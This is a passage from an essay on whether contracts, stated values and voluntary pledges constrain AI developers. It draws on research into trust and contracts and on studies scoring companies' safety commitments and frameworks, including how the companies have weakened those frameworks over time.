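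Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan studied trust more directly in *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002). In their experiments, people repeatedly decided whether to trust a partner. Some could use binding contracts and others only unenforceable ones. When the experimenters later took the contracts away, people who had used binding contracts trusted their partners less than those who had used unenforceable ones. The people with binding contracts had attributed their partners' good behaviour to the contracts, so they had learned little about their partners.

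Magee's *Doing Away with Lawyers* quotes Malhotra's warning that very detailed contracts take away people's ability "to cooperate, to experiment, and to adjust". That is a drawback in a charity partnership, but in a surveillance contract the developer may want to take away that freedom. The finding about what people learn applies better to AI developers. If OpenAI keeps a safety commitment that an attorney general can enforce, the public can't tell whether OpenAI would have kept it anyway. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 was more informative because no contract required it.

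Even unenforceable terms can influence behaviour. Kessler and Leider (2011), in *Norms and Contracting*, let people agree on simple contracts before playing one of four games. The most effective contract always included a "handshake", an unenforceable agreement to do what was best for the pair. In three of the four games, no contract did better than the handshake alone. Kessler and Leider think the agreement worked by establishing a norm that people disliked breaking.

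This is the best argument for the reported sentence in Google's agreement that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance. An officer who has read it may hesitate, even if no court would enforce it. But the players in the experiment both gained from following the norm, whereas the officer might gain from ignoring it. The officer can also read in the same agreement that Google has no veto over lawful operations.

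### Do contracts and trust work better together?

*How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust* (Lumineau, 2017) describes a long-running disagreement among researchers about whether contracts crowd out trust between companies or support it. For *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, Poppo and Zenger (2002) surveyed managers who bought information services from other firms. Customised contracts and close, cooperative relationships tended to occur together, and managers who reported both were more satisfied with the results. Poppo and Zenger argue that a contract makes expectations clear, while trust helps the parties deal with whatever the contract leaves out.

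Actual contracts show a similar pattern. *Formal Contracts in the Presence of Relational Enforcement Mechanisms* examined 52 joint technology projects in telecommunications and microelectronics. Firms that frequently made such deals wrote more detailed contracts and were more likely to include penalties. They may simply have learned from earlier deals what could go wrong.

Neither study can show that contracts cause trust, because partners who already get on well may find it easier to write a good contract. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in a laboratory by varying trust and contract enforcement separately. Better enforcement greatly increased the gains from trade when trust was high. More trust also greatly increased those gains when enforcement was good, but had no effect when enforcement was poor.

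This is stronger evidence about ordinary business than the older experiments, because it tests both things at once and agrees with the surveys. It suggests that a developer should not expect a well-drafted usage restriction to make up for a hostile relationship with an agency, or a friendly relationship to make up for being unable to check what the agency does. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon fits this quite well, since the contract contained both limits but Anthropic couldn't monitor compliance with them, and by the end neither side trusted the other.

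The results carry over less well to a promise that protects outsiders, because all these studies measure success by how the two parties fare. A developer and an agency could trust each other completely, have an excellent contract and cooperate on something the developer had promised the public it would never do.

### Values on the website and values at work

*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) reports that 85% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had a section of their website about their values. The most common value was innovation, which 80% listed. *The Value of Corporate Values* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2011), an early draft of the same research, found no correlation between the values a firm advertised and those its employees, or even its managers, held.

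*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared firms' performance with the values they advertised and with employees' views of top managers, taken from surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute. Advertised values appeared irrelevant to performance, but firms did better when employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical. Klein (2013), in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture*, points out that we can't tell from the data which came first, since employees may think better of managers whose company is doing well.

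This is a good reason to ignore an AI company's statement that it values responsibility, but a weaker reason to ignore a specific prohibition. Staff and journalists could compare a particular contract with Google's old weapons ban, while "integrity" on a website doesn't rule anything out. The study in effect recommends asking employees whether their leaders' actions match their words. Outsiders have very little of this evidence for AI developers, and DeepMind's lifelong ban on disparaging the company makes it harder to collect.

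Guiso and his colleagues also found that publicly traded firms were worse at sustaining integrity. According to Chicago Booth, they think this is because investors take a long time to notice the value of a good culture, so managers who want a high share price now will tend to choose short-term profit over keeping their word. As evidence, they note that after a company first appears on the list of the best employers, its share price rises slowly over several years instead of jumping.

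Anthropic became a test of this when it listed in November 2026. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the general votes, so impatient shareholders can't easily replace them. But the founders and much of the staff own stock and can watch its price every day. Guiso and his colleagues compared different firms, so their result doesn't show how much or how quickly a single company changes after it lists.

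### How AI companies score on their voluntary promises

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and security, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

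All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. But the average score for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. This is roughly what the theory of relational contracts predicts, since companies did best on a promise that was profitable to keep. However, the scores measure published evidence, and companies have good reasons to be discreet about security, so some may have protected their weights well without publishing how.

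Some high scores are also misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made neither got full marks. The study also can't show that the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better.

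At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made a promise that was easier to check, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen had failed to meet at least one part of the promise.

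*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a framework. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which gives some credit to two of the eight, IBM for summarising its existing practices and Samsung for publishing a framework for AI that runs on devices. Two years after the summit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recorded no framework from the French company Mistral or from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI.

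Publishing a document is one of the easiest promises for a company to keep, so it is a bad sign that up to 40% of signatories failed to do it. They faced no obvious consequences. Concern for reputation may have more influence on the most prominent developers, all of which did publish.

The published frameworks often commit the companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so these scores are less bad than they look. But a company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could do much better without inventing anything.

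Stelling and colleagues judged the documents, not whether companies followed them, but they noticed some failures. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the safety report it had promised. The draft of xAI's safety framework had set specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published a month after the model's release, left the thresholds out.

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies for its index. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute campaigns on catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share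 its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalised companies that release their models openly. The grades reflect the panel's values, but anyone can check the changes to the pause promises in the companies' own documents.

The institute admits that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. A company with an impressive policy that everyone ignored could outscore one with conscientious staff and little paperwork. Scorecards are therefore much better for comparing written promises with one another than for comparing them with culture.

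*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks. Of the changes that altered an existing commitment, 75% weakened it, removed it or moved it to a less prominent or non-binding place. That figure excludes 173 commitments that the companies added. Including them lowers the share to just under half of all changes. Some additions may be trivial, so the true share probably lies between the two figures.

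Zhu found that the companies' own announcements left out 64% of the important changes or mentioned them only in general terms, including 30% that were missing entirely. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened their policies, compared with 52% of the improvements. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions while removing the example of a doubling in speed from one threshold.

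AI models did much of the classification, and their labels often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure. The models were more consistent in classifying which changes weakened a commitment.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no outside body could demand a justification when Anthropic revised its scaling policy in May 2025. California now requires companies to justify any material change, but they can do so in general terms without listing what they changed. Zhu wants the law to require a list of every altered commitment and whether it became stronger or weaker. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of several revisions, which let readers find every change. It did not publish one for its largest revision, in February 2026, and Zhu found that the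 company's account of that revision did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 important changes.
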